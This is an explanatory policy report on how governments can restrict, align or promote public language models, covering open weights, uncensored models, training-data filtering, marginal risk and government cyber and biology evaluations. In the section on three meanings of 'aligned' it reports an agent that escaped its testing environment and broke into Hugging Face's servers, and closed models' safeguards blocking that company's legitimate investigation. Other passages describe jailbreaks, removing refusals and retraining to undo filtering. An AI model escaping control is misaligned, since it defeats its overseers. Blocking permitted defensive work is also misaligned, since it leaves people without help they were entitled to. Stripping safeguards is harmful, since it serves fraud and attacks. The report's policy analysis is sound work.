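# Why governments restrict, align or promote publicly available language models

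## What a government can decide about public language models

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and produces text in reply, such as an answer, a translation or a piece of working software. Developers train one on a very large body of writing, adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until the output becomes useful. The weights hold what the model has learned and determine what it produces for any given input. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries and international organisations, puts the cost of training a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars, but copying the finished weights costs almost nothing.

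Anyone who has a model's weights can run the model and change it, usually by fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on new examples. Fine-tuning takes far less money, skill and computing power than building a model from scratch. A hospital can fine-tune a model to write medical notes, and a fraudster can fine-tune the same model until it stops refusing requests.

Governments have reasons both to promote and to restrict public language models. Countries compete to supply the models that businesses and researchers build on, and a country that holds its own models back may lose those users to a rival. But the same models can help someone run a scam, break into a computer network or work towards building a weapon. How much a government can do to manage these competing interests depends first on how the developer gives people access to the model.

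### Levels of access

*Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) rejects the common division of models into open and closed as a false dichotomy. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) sets out six levels of release, from systems that only the developer's staff can access to systems whose every component anyone can download. Four positions on that range matter most here.

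At the closed end, only the developer's staff use the model. Outsiders may not know that it exists, and a government cannot make rules about a model it has never heard of unless it requires developers to report their models.

The next option is a trusted-user programme. In April 2026 the American developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could build complete cyberattacks without human help, and offered it only to selected defenders. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who are Anthropic researchers, report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026) that these defenders found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had a comparable tool. By June Anthropic was adding 150 organisations in 15 countries, Semafor reported in *Trump signs AI order after delay* (2026). A programme of that size is no longer small, but it is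 still far from a public release.

At the third level, anyone with an account can use the model, either through an app such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface (API), which lets other companies' software send it requests. The model runs on computers under the developer's control, and users see only its replies. A closed model can therefore be fully public. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, counts the models behind ChatGPT as closed because nobody outside the company can download the weights, even though people all over the world use them. A model can also move from one level to another. The Chinese developer Moonshot AI was already selling subscriptions to Kimi K3, the model that sharpened the dispute over open weights in 2026, before it published the weights (Krywko, 2026, *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*).

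At the fourth level, the developer puts the weights on the internet for anyone to download. Many people call such models open source, usually wrongly, since most developers withhold the training data and code, but control over a model depends on its weights.

| Level of access | Who can use the model | Can the developer monitor use and block users? | Can it patch the model? | Can it withdraw the model? |
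|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff only | The developer's employees | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Trusted-user programme | People and organisations the developer has vetted | Yes, while the model stays on servers it controls, though a user may share a login | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
| Public app or API | Anyone with an account | Yes, though it sees the requests and seldom what becomes of the answers | Yes, for everyone at once | Yes |
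| Downloadable weights | Anyone with the file and enough hardware | Only on a copy that it hosts itself | Only for users who choose to install the new version | No. Websites can remove the file, but existing copies stay in use |

Control at the middle two levels is called structured access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), which credits the idea to Toby Shevlane, describes it as offering a model's abilities through an interface where the developer can enforce its rules, watch for abuse and revoke access. In 2026 Anthropic found that people had used its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and it banned and reported the accounts. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, attributes that discovery partly to the models running on a system the company oversees. If those users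 had run a downloaded model on their own machines, the developer would have had no accounts to inspect.

This control is incomplete. Users of closed models find wordings that get around the safeguards, which is known as jailbreaking, and some developers sell fine-tuning through the API, which can also override a hosted model's guardrails. The developer of a closed model can still respond after noticing a problem.

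### Why nobody can take weights back

A model's weights are stored in a file, and anyone who has downloaded it can run the model without contacting the developer, so the developer cannot cut off their access. They can also pass the file to others, so there is no complete list of who holds it. *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), gives the example of the French company Mistral AI, which released one of its models over BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

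Some obstacles to misuse remain after a model is released, though they work best against people who obey the law or won't make the effort to get around it. Bengio and colleagues note that removing a model from a hosting site significantly hinders casual misusers, but not determined ones. Large models are also harder to run. GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026, has about 744 billion weights, and even its compressed versions need powerful hardware, according to IlSoftware.it in *GLM-5.3 sfida i big dell'AI*. People who want to run a model that large will often rent space in a commercial data centre, where NTIA points out that legal takedown requests are more likely to work. Z.ai's licence also requires a security review from certain companies that sell access to the model, once their revenue passes a set threshold.

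Publishing a model's weights also makes its flaws harder to fix. The host of a closed model can quickly fix a flaw for every user. A developer that has published weights can only release corrected ones and hope that people switch, and anyone who wants the flaw can keep using the old version.

As a result, a developer can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of the problem in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. (Z.ai co-wrote the framework, so the point comes partly from a company that publishes its own weights.) The asymmetry gives governments a reason to decide before release, since they can reverse a mistaken refusal but not a mistaken permission. But this argument assumes that waiting does little harm. Users who move to a foreign model in the meantime may not come back, and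 if an equally capable foreign model is already available to download, holding back the domestic one prevents little harm. The amount prevented depends on the release's marginal risk, which is the harm it adds beyond what people could do anyway.

A decision to keep weights closed also does not guarantee that they stay closed. In 2022 Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion as a hosted service, intending to publish the weights later, but they leaked after 12 days. For the strongest models, theft is the more serious risk. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed, publicly documented case of such theft as of December 2025, but they doubted that AI data centres could withstand the most capable attackers.

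### The government's options

A government can do at least seven different things about a public model. They are easy to confuse because one law can do several of them.

- It can promote release, for instance by paying for open-weight models or adopting them in its own offices.
- It can leave release alone. NTIA recommended a watchful form of this in 2024. It judged the evidence insufficient either to justify restrictions on open weights or to rule them out for good, and advised the government to track the risks and keep itself ready to act. More than 70 companies, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among them, asked in July 2026 for something similar when they urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights.
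- It can require tests before a developer offers a model to the public. A test changes nothing by itself, so the rule also has to say who may act on a bad result.
- It can restrict domestic models, by forbidding developers to publish weights above some level of capability or by deciding who may have access. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* goes furthest here and would have regulators, instead of developers, run the tiers of access.
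- It can bar foreign models, wholly or from certain uses. American Action Forum, in *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate*, lists measures that the Trump administration was considering in 2026 against Chinese developers, from a trade blacklist to public pressure on the American companies that use their models.
- It can fund safeguards or require them. Public money for research into safer models leaves developers free to ignore the results, which a legal duty does not.
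- It can delay deployment, holding a model for a fixed period while testers and defenders work, after which release goes ahead.

Developers already delay some releases voluntarily. In 2019 OpenAI published its model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months while it studied the risks. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026, gave it to chosen partners and published the weights about two weeks later, after security checks. In The Standard's article *China's Z.ai says new model nears Anthropic's Mythos 5 in cyber-defence tests*, an AI governance researcher at the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said that, to his knowledge, no Chinese laboratory had publicly given safety as its reason for such a delay before. Solaiman estimated in 2023 that substantial research into a system's effects on society takes longer than two weeks, at least several weeks and sometimes years.

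The executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 combines several of the seven. It asks developers to give the government access to models with advanced cyber capabilities up to 30 days before other partners get them, as Gold (2026) reported in *Trump signs executive order asking for access to new AI models*. Participation is voluntary and the order disclaims any mandatory licensing, so on paper it provides for testing and delay but not for a veto or a ban. But *Trump signs executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* (Tom's Hardware) notes that the order also gives government agencies a part in choosing the trusted partners, and this gives them a say over access. By October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) described the arrangement as de facto licensing, when the government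 had still not published the framework.

Mandatory tests can also become trade barriers, even if the officials who vote for them don't intend it. On the day of Trump's executive order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. The Decoder observed in *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* that such a rule would favour large, well-funded companies and could shut cheap Chinese open models out of the American market.

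### Three things "aligning" a model can mean

People often describe the aim of requiring or funding safeguards as "aligned" models, but "aligned" covers at least three separate properties.

A model may refuse to help with serious harm, such as an attack on a power grid, where the danger comes from the user. It may also stay under its operator's control, keeping to its task and the limits the operator has set. This protects against danger from the model itself, which can arise even when everyone involved means well. Finally, a model may voice the political views that a government approves of and avoid others, which is called political conformity below. Political conformity has no necessary connection with either kind of safety.

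An incident in July 2026 showed the difference between the first two, refusal and control. An agent (a model set up to take actions on its own) that ran on OpenAI's models escaped its testing environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company whose site hosts many of the world's open-weight models. This was a failure of control, because no criminal had asked for the attack. Refusal then worked too broadly and hindered the defenders. When Hugging Face's staff tried to analyse the break-in with closed models, the safeguards misclassified the investigation as an attack and blocked it, so the staff finished the job with an open-weight model from Z.ai.

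Researchers treat misuse and loss of control as separate areas of work. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) puts the misuse of open-weight models under one heading, with research into making models unlearn dangerous abilities and tracing harmful copies, and loss of control under another, with research into whether one AI system can reliably supervise another. Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks that open release amplifies because they see no substantial evidence that publishing weights makes it worse, but they still include it among the dangers for which they adopt red lines. Making a model more controllable can even conflict with preventing misuse, because a downloaded model that faithfully obeys whoever operates it will also obey a criminal. Better control therefore doesn't prevent misuse unless the model also refuses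 harmful requests and continues to do so after it is downloaded.

A state may want some of these and not others. Armed forces have strong reasons to want a model that stays under control, but much weaker reasons to want one that refuses their orders. The Pentagon blacklisted Anthropic as a "supply chain risk" after a disagreement over the guardrails in its models on classified military systems. The same government may still want refusals for everyone else, which requires safeguards that depend on the user. Anthropic offers something similar with Mythos 5, a version of a public model with the cybersecurity safeguards removed, which only vetted organisations can use. This arrangement requires a closed model, because anyone can download published weights.

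Governments differ more over political conformity. A government that polices speech will want it from every model its citizens can reach. The United States has a narrower July 2025 order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which sets conditions on what federal agencies may buy, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Shifts US AI Policy Toward National Security*. A government could make every model conform politically and still have models that explain how to attack a water supply or that escape a test environment.

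A government that allows the release of a capable model accepts harm that it may be unable to stop later. If it holds the model back, it may lose users, income and influence to a rival whose model does much the same harm anyway. The government can restrict its public models, pay to align them, or slow their deployment. Whether the trade-off between harm and competitiveness justifies any of these steps should depend on how much danger the release adds, how readily users would switch to a foreign model, whether the safeguards last, and what the rival does next.

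## Uncensored models and the safeguards that survive release

Refusals are the safeguard most people notice. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, and because that training changes the weights, the model still refuses them after the weights are published. An uncensored model is one that someone has altered, or trained from the start, to rarely refuse requests, so users can ask it directly without a jailbreak.

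The definition covers a model's behaviour but not its knowledge, so an uncensored model may answer every question about growing a pathogen and get every answer wrong. The word "uncensored" also doesn't indicate which refusals have been removed, and developers train models to refuse for very different reasons.

### Four hard cases

Altered models often comply with harmful requests that they used to refuse. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) compared altered and unaltered models on requests for harmful instructions, such as scripts for phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords. The altered models complied with more than 75% of the requests, while the unaltered ones complied with almost none.

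If someone retrained a Chinese model only to speak freely on subjects where Chinese rules expect silence or the official line, it would still refuse to write the phishing message. It therefore wouldn't be uncensored under the definition above, although its users would probably call it that. Measurements can also obscure this distinction. Sokhansanj based some of the test requests on Chinese regulations, including those on social stability and national security, and counted a full or partial answer as compliance with an unsafe request. A high score could mean that a model helps swindlers, discusses subjects the Chinese government restricts, or both.

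A model for writing fiction may produce sexual scenes that mainstream models won't, and that adults in many countries may lawfully read and write. 10a Labs' *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), a survey by an AI security firm, lists 92 projects for sexual roleplay or storytelling on the code-sharing site GitHub. The most popular runs on a model made for explicit fiction. Others use a general-purpose uncensored model or have the user choose one, so a tool meant for romance may also answer questions about malware.

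Security tools are harder still, because attackers and defenders ask the same questions. Hugging Face's staff ran into this problem in July 2026, when closed models blocked their investigation of a break-in. 10a Labs counted 257 cybersecurity tools that use or recommend uncensored models, and nine projects dedicated to generating malware. One programmer had published a hacking assistant and a malware generator that both ran on an uncensored model anyone could download. The firm points out that nobody had modified the model further to make these tools. Their malicious purpose came from the standing instructions, connected tools and interface built around the model.

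A law against uncensored models would ban malware generators, novelists' assistants and defenders' tools alike. It could also miss unaltered models that answer dangerous requests. A small model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, one of five unaltered models in Sokhansanj's test, complied with 39% of the unsafe requests. The law would also treat a model that never refuses but lacks dangerous knowledge as worse than one that has such knowledge and refuses until somebody retrains it. A state that wants to prevent a particular harm has to target it specifically, for instance by banning the sale of malware generators or limiting released models' knowledge of biological weapons.

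### How many there are, and what people build with them

Nobody has a full count, and the estimates depend on what the researchers searched for. Sokhansanj looked on Hugging Face for model pages whose names, labels or descriptions contained words such as "uncensored", and by 9 September 2025 had collected 8,608 of them from 1,303 accounts. The search terms included "roleplay", so the total may take in fiction models whose makers never touched a refusal. Even so, this is a small corner of a site that held more than two million models at the time. The 8,608 had about 43 million downloads between them, not much more than the 38 million of one popular model from the Chinese company Alibaba. (One person can download a file many times, so neither figure is a count of users.)

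Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 of the altered models and to the five unaltered ones. On average, the altered models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unaltered models with 19.2%. GPT-5 graded the answers, and its compliance grades matched Sokhansanj's own for 99.7% of a sample of 300. Some altered models with 14 billion weights complied as often as others five times their size. Only about 3% of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense, so removing refusals had not broken the models. But the sample of 20 models was small and favoured large and recent ones.

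The number of new uncensored models grew fastest in the second half of 2024 and slowed by the summer of 2025. Sokhansanj linked the slowdown to a shortage of notable new models to alter. Publication then sped up again. According to 10a Labs, people published about 89 newly uncensored models a month in the 22 months before November 2025, and about 338 a month over the next four and a half months, after a new tool had automated the work. By early March 2026, the firm had found 3,471 original uncensored models on Hugging Face, plus 8,164 compressed copies that run more easily on home computers.

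The source of the underlying models has changed too. Versions of Chinese models made up 1% of new uncensored releases in early 2024 and 55% in the second quarter of 2025, and since then the Chinese and Western shares have been roughly equal. 10a Labs attributes the change to people altering whichever good models they can download. If the United States stopped publishing weights, the people who make uncensored models would still have about half their current supply.

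10a Labs found 1,643 applications on GitHub that use an uncensored model, recommend one or select one by default. General chatbots make up 37% of them, cybersecurity tools 16% and document-processing tools another 16%. Sexual fiction and roleplay projects make up less than 6%, and coding tools and other specialised uses account for most of the rest. The firm classified 411 applications, or 25%, as explicitly malicious and the other 75% as ambiguous.

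The 25% figure comes from a classification scheme that had no category for harmless applications, so every document tool that wasn't malicious counted as ambiguous. "Malicious" covered hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that specifically exploits the absence of guardrails, which could include lawful sexual fiction. A language model classified the projects, and no human checked its accuracy. Most of the projects are also obscure, averaging about seven "stars", which GitHub users give to bookmark projects they like.

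Still, criminals do use these models. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) describes an earlier investigation of 212 real malicious applications, which wrote phishing emails, built fake websites and produced code for exploiting software flaws. Some of the services behind them ran on uncensored models. Neither the download counts nor the GitHub survey can show how much crime results, because people run downloaded models in private.

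People had repackaged each original uncensored model in the 10a Labs survey an average of 2.4 times, often under other accounts and on other sites, so a model can remain available after its original page is removed. But three accounts had made 52% of the compressed copies, and Hugging Face no longer hosts one of those accounts' models. Pressure on a few accounts and hosting sites could therefore make uncensored models harder for casual users to find.

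### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

People can remove the refusals from open-weight models, often at little cost. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, explains that this is possible because safety training often acts as a "wrapper" around abilities the model still has. A more durable safeguard would keep the model from acquiring the dangerous ability. Developers can attempt this through data filtering, which means removing the relevant documents from the training text.

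The main test of the idea is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025). The team, which included researchers from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), the British government body that tests advanced AI, trained several models from scratch with 6.9 billion weights each. Each model was trained on about 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), but for some the team first removed documents related to biological weapons. An automatic search for suspicious terms cleared more than 90% of the documents. In the stricter version, the team discarded all the rest. In a milder version, used for the last stage of training, it used a small classifier to select which flagged documents to keep. The filtering took less than 1% as much computing power as the training.

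For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the models on a stand-in, biology that a weapon-maker would need but that is harmless by itself. They used a public multiple-choice exam, but always choosing the longest answer scored 46% on questions with four options, so they dropped questions that models could get right without reading them. On a harder version, in which the models never saw the options side by side, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

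The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by training the models on the kind of material they had removed. The filtered models substantially resisted 10,000 rounds of this training, on about 300 million tokens. It took less than a tenth as much training to defeat safeguards that developers add after the main training. The team also trained the models on ordinary encyclopedia text, as a business might do with its own documents. One of the added safeguards quickly stopped working, even though nobody was trying to remove it, while the filtered models did not regain the missing knowledge. This matters to governments because a company could accidentally disable such a safeguard while adapting an open-weight model for an innocent purpose.

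Filtering failed when the models were given the missing information. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions from the summaries of biology papers and gave the models each summary along with its question. The filtered models performed well because they could still read and reason about the text. A model connected to a search engine can get missing information in much the same way. The team notes that this may add little danger, since anyone who can search for the information can also read it without a model. That is a fair reply for a single fact but a weaker one for a long project, where a model might find and combine material from dozens of papers faster than a novice could. Adding a second safeguard made the models worse at using the supplied text, but no combination of safeguards withstood an attacker who both retrained the model and supplied the text.

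Filtering also seems to remove knowledge but not tendencies. Other researchers filtered out toxic writing and found that the resulting models were sometimes easier to provoke into bad behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model can learn to insult people or comply with harmful requests from almost any text, because neither depends on precise facts, whereas detailed virology comes from a small set of documents.

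### How well the result has held up

Later experiments consistently show that filtering weakens the targeted ability and leaves most others intact, but their results differ on how long the effect lasts when someone tries to undo it.

*Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (Rathi and Radford, 2026) used medicine as the stand-in and trained models with up to 1.8 billion weights. Hiding individual words and phrases did less damage to neighbouring subjects such as biology than discarding whole documents. The largest model trained with words and phrases hidden predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were discarded, the figure was about one-thirtieth. The gap widened as the models grew, which is encouraging because the models that worry governments are far larger than any in these experiments.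 Hiding words and phrases also made it easier to train the model to refuse medical questions. A model filtered by whole documents learned this badly and refused ordinary requests almost as often as medical ones.

In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also removed medical documents, then measured how much medical text a model needed to match an unfiltered one. A model with about one billion weights and no other protection caught up after about 100,000 tokens. When the researchers also periodically trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents, it needed about 2.1 million tokens, or 20 times as many. Both figures are far below the 300 million tokens in *Deep Ignorance*, but the studies used different measures. Glarou and Jaggi measured how well a model predicts medical text, while O'Brien and colleagues gave theirs an exam on a narrower subject.

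Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), several of whom work at UK AISI, present the most pointed challenge in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*. Protein models learn from the sequences of molecules that make up proteins, and biologists use them to predict things such as the effects of a mutation. When the team left viral proteins out of the training data, the models got worse at predictions about viruses, mostly within one family, and stayed about as good at everything else. Retraining on the missing sequences restored almost all of the lost performance and cost about $80 in computing time even for the largest model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) had already warned policymakers that such models might recover in this way.

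| Study | Largest model | Left out of training | What it took to undo the filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | 6.9 billion weights | Biology related to weapons | Substantial resistance through about 300 million tokens |
| Rathi and Radford | 1.8 billion weights | Medicine | 1.5 times (documents) to 13 times (words) as much text as undoing a safeguard added after training |
| Glarou and Jaggi | 1 billion weights | Medicine | About 100,000 tokens, or 2.1 million with added suppression |
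| Maiwald and colleagues | 3 billion weights | Viral proteins | About $80 of computing time |

Maiwald and colleagues also estimate that reversing the safeguard in *Deep Ignorance* would cost less than $100. A single retraining run of the size that O'Brien and colleagues used costs about $50. But the estimate assumes that the attacker already has a suitable set of documents, and Maiwald and colleagues concede that some attackers have neither the documents nor the skill. O'Brien and colleagues had already written that 300 million tokens is not a large amount of training, and that they expected the documents to be the bottleneck. Their own documents and the accompanying exams cost more than $200,000 to make, and the documents cover only harmless stand-ins.

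The two teams disagree less than their titles suggest. In both accounts, computing power is cheap, and filtering protects a model as long as the missing material is hard to gather. The protein researchers already had the sequences they had removed, so they did not have to gather them. Someone who wanted to restore weapons knowledge to a language model would have to find the right texts, judge which were accurate and prepare them for training, and a person who can do that may not need much help from the model.

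### What a state can buy

A rule that requires refusals in open-weight models is effective only in copies that nobody has altered. It still has some value, because uncensored models account for a small share of downloads and most users probably run models with the refusals intact. It gives little protection against people who look for a model without them.

Required filtering protects more against novices with harmful intentions and no specialist knowledge, who could neither assemble the missing texts nor check the model's answers, than against government laboratories or well-funded groups, which it would do little to stop. It probably does little to prevent fraud or hacking either. None of these experiments tried to remove a model's ability to help with those crimes, which depends on fluent writing and programming, and a developer can hardly leave these skills out of a useful model. A filtering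 rule is best suited to narrow bodies of knowledge that few legitimate users need, and parts of virology fit that description better than most subjects.

Such a rule would also have to take effect before training starts. A developer can add refusals to a finished model in the last weeks before release, but filtering its training data at that stage would mean retraining it from scratch, at full cost. The rule would therefore cover only future models.

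Checking compliance would be difficult. Several large developers have announced that they filter their training data, but O'Brien and colleagues found that none gave precise details of what they removed or how they tested the result. An inspector who only asks a model dangerous questions can't tell whether it lacks the knowledge or has been trained to refuse. Only a model that has the knowledge can be made to answer with little retraining after release, so the inspector would have to try retraining it. A legal standard would have to specify how much retraining the model must withstand and by what measure, and the published results range from 100,000 tokens to 300 million.

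Filtering also hinders legitimate users, because vaccine researchers need some of the same virology. A developer can reduce this problem by releasing open weights to the public while keeping the sensitive knowledge somewhere it controls and giving specialists structured access. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that the host of a closed model could connect trusted users to a database of the sensitive material. Maiwald and colleagues describe experimental training methods that confine the knowledge to a removable part of the model, so that a developer could publish the model without that part and reserve the complete version for vetted laboratories.

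Foreign open-weight models limit the value of a filtering rule too, since a novice can download one whose developer left the virology in.

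## How much danger public availability adds

If a novice can already download a foreign model that retains its knowledge of virology, a domestic developer adds little danger by publishing a similar one. A government deciding whether to stop a release therefore needs to know both how dangerous the model is and how much of the harm would happen anyway.

A release's marginal risk is the expected harm if the model becomes public, minus the expected harm if people have only the tools otherwise available to them. Expected harm is the sum of each possible harm's size multiplied by its probability. A release that slightly raises the chance of a catastrophe can therefore have a higher marginal risk than one that is certain to cause a few more scams.

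How much danger public availability adds depends heavily on which other tools the analyst compares public models with. The invented figures below show how many serious computer break-ins a country might expect in a year, assuming that each does the same damage. The figure is lower for closed models than for open ones because closed models' safeguards stop some criminals.

| Best tool that criminals can use | Break-ins a year | What the new model adds by comparison |
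|---|---|---|
| Search engines and ordinary hacking software | 100 | 60 |
| Closed models with safeguards | 130 | 30 |
| Open-weight models already published | 150 | 10 |
| The new open-weight model | 160 | |

A critic can say that the new model adds 60 break-ins compared with the internet, while its developer can say that it adds 10 compared with models already published, and both are right. A government deciding whether to allow this release should use the figure of 10, because refusal would not remove those earlier models. Even 10 may be too high. If a foreign rival is going to publish an equally capable model in six months, refusal would prevent about five break-ins before then and none afterwards. The figure of 60 matters for other decisions, such as how much to spend on protecting hospitals, which have to deal with every attack, whichever model the attackers used.

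### From a research framework to American policy

*On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) gave the debate over open weights its usual method for assessing how much public availability adds to a misuse risk. The method has six steps and is based on threat modelling, the practice in computer security of working out who might attack a system and how. An analyst identifies the threat and the people behind it, then describes the existing risk and the existing defences. The analyst then looks for evidence that open models add to the risk, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining assumptions.

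The team checked seven published studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. On their own, those six hadn't shown that open models made society less safe, though they weren't necessarily wrong. Several team members worked for organisations with an interest in open release, including Meta and Hugging Face.

The framework doesn't always support release, though. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk considerable for faked sexual images of real people. Open image generators could be fine-tuned to depict a particular person, many ran on an ordinary phone or laptop, and users could easily bypass the guardrails. They judged the risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the same models.

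The US government adopted the same approach a few months later. NTIA's *Background*, a chapter of the agency's July 2024 report on open weights, counts a risk as marginal only if it exceeds the risks from closed models, from other technology such as search engines, and from weights already released. This definition comes closest to the figure of 10 in the example. Most of those who sent NTIA comments supported the approach, including Meta, Microsoft and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. In *Policy Approaches and Recommendations*, NTIA advised leaving open weights unrestricted for now but keeping the option to restrict some classes of model later.

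NTIA acknowledged a serious problem with this advice. Researchers mostly study models that have already been released, so the evidence for restricting a model might appear only after its release. The government can then restrict only later models.

Officials have since done much of the monitoring. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced models for the American government, evaluated DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which Moonshot AI released in November 2025. In 2026 CAISI and UK AISI tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 before its weights were public. Moonshot opened the model to users on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The two agencies published their results on 23 July, only four days before that deadline, and they had no authority over Moonshot, which is based in Beijing.

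The findings behind NTIA's advice are also dated. In 2024, NTIA judged in its *Public Safety* chapter that no model available at the time, open or closed, helped people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons more than the internet did. It called the marginal risk of cyberattacks uncertain and expected phishing to be the most significant near-term problem. Kapoor and colleagues knew of no evidence that criminals had successfully used open models to find software flaws automatically. These judgements concern the models of early 2024, and better evidence now exists on both biology and hacking.

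### Biology: a large trial with older models

The strongest evidence on whether language models help novices do laboratory biology comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Hong, Kleinman and colleagues recruited 153 people from the Boston area with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, to work in a fully equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, while the other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI.

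The tasks modelled the work of building a virus from its known genetic sequence. Participants received goals but had to find the methods themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked. The main outcome was completing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with access to the models (5.2%) and five with only the internet (6.6%) completed all three.

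This is weak evidence that the models made no difference, because so few people finished. The researchers planned the trial assuming that about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group would succeed. At the success rate they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

Hong and colleagues therefore also pooled the results of all five tasks in the trial. They estimated that a novice with a model was about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the models could have made people somewhat less successful or more than twice as successful. Other results suggest a modest benefit. The group with models was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps and successfully grew cells about six days sooner. But the models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and both groups rated YouTube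 as more helpful than any single model.

A government might find the upper part of that interval alarming. At its top, the success rate for the three core tasks together would be 2.35 times the internet group's, so about 15 novices in 100 would finish instead of 6 or 7. Completing these tasks still falls far short of carrying out an attack. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work, and never asked anyone to combine the tasks into one project.

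The trial also doesn't show what publishing weights adds, because it compared closed models only with the internet. The researchers used the models without safety classifiers, which are separate programs that screen conversations for dangerous content. That makes the conditions somewhat closer to those of a downloaded model, which a user can run without such screening. But the trial didn't test how much more a novice could do with a new open-weight model than with a closed model that has its classifiers on, or than with the open-weight models already available.

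The result also doesn't show how much a late-2026 model would help. The newest models in the trial, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, became available to participants only in its last weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst case and point to newer, specialised biology models that make far fewer errors when analysing sequences. Sequence errors were one of the main obstacles for participants, so later models may help more with assembling DNA. They may help less with manual skills such as keeping cells free of contamination, which people seem to learn better by watching. Users may also become more skilled, since the participants had only four hours of training in using a model.

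Because the interval is so wide, it makes sense to prefer measures that would do little harm if the danger turns out to be small, such as leaving weapons-related virology out of the training data. A ban on all capable open-weight models would need much stronger evidence, because it would also stop the many uses unrelated to biology.

### Cyberattacks: what Kimi K3 can do

Governments have more direct evidence on hacking, because testers can let a model attack a simulated network and watch how far it gets. The joint assessment of Kimi K3 by UK AISI / CAISI (2026) included two such tests.

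In one test, Kimi K3 received 41 known flaws in the software that runs web code inside the Chrome browser and had to turn each into a working attack. Full success meant being able to run any code on the target, which lets an attacker take it over. Kimi K3 never achieved this, while the strongest American models did so for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. Kimi K3 got further towards a working attack than Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at hacking until then. It scored 32% on the test's overall measure, against 24% for GLM-5.2.

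The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model started with access to the network. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and step 28.5 for the strongest American models. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, while the best closed models did so in six or seven out of ten.

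The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself once somebody had given it access to the network. But the simulated network had no staff or software defending it and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers had deliberately built in a route for the attack. The result is therefore weak evidence of how Kimi K3 would perform against a well-defended network. The estimate of its overall hacking ability is also uncertain because it is based only on the 41 browser flaws.

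In the assessment, the danger Kimi K3 added depended on which models it was compared with. It was clearly weaker than the best closed models, but the testers had turned off those models' outer safeguards, which the public versions have on. Kimi K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks. A criminal without the skill to get around a closed model's safeguards might therefore do more with Kimi K3 than with a stronger model that refuses. Compared with earlier open-weight models, Kimi K3 added some danger, including the ability to complete an attack occasionally, but the increase was limited. Moonshot later published the weights under its own licence. About a month after the joint assessment, Z.ai published GLM-5.3, which again changed what the next release would be compared with.

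### What attackers did with DeepSeek's model

Investigations of real attacks add to test results by showing which models criminals and spies choose to use. On 29 October 2026 the American security company CrowdStrike reported that a Chinese-linked espionage group, which it calls Vapor Panda, had used AI agents against more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries over 11 days, starting on 17 October. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026), the targets included foreign ministries, telecom companies, and American defence and semiconductor firms. The agents ran mostly on DeepSeek but also used a second commercial model that CrowdStrike couldn't identify.

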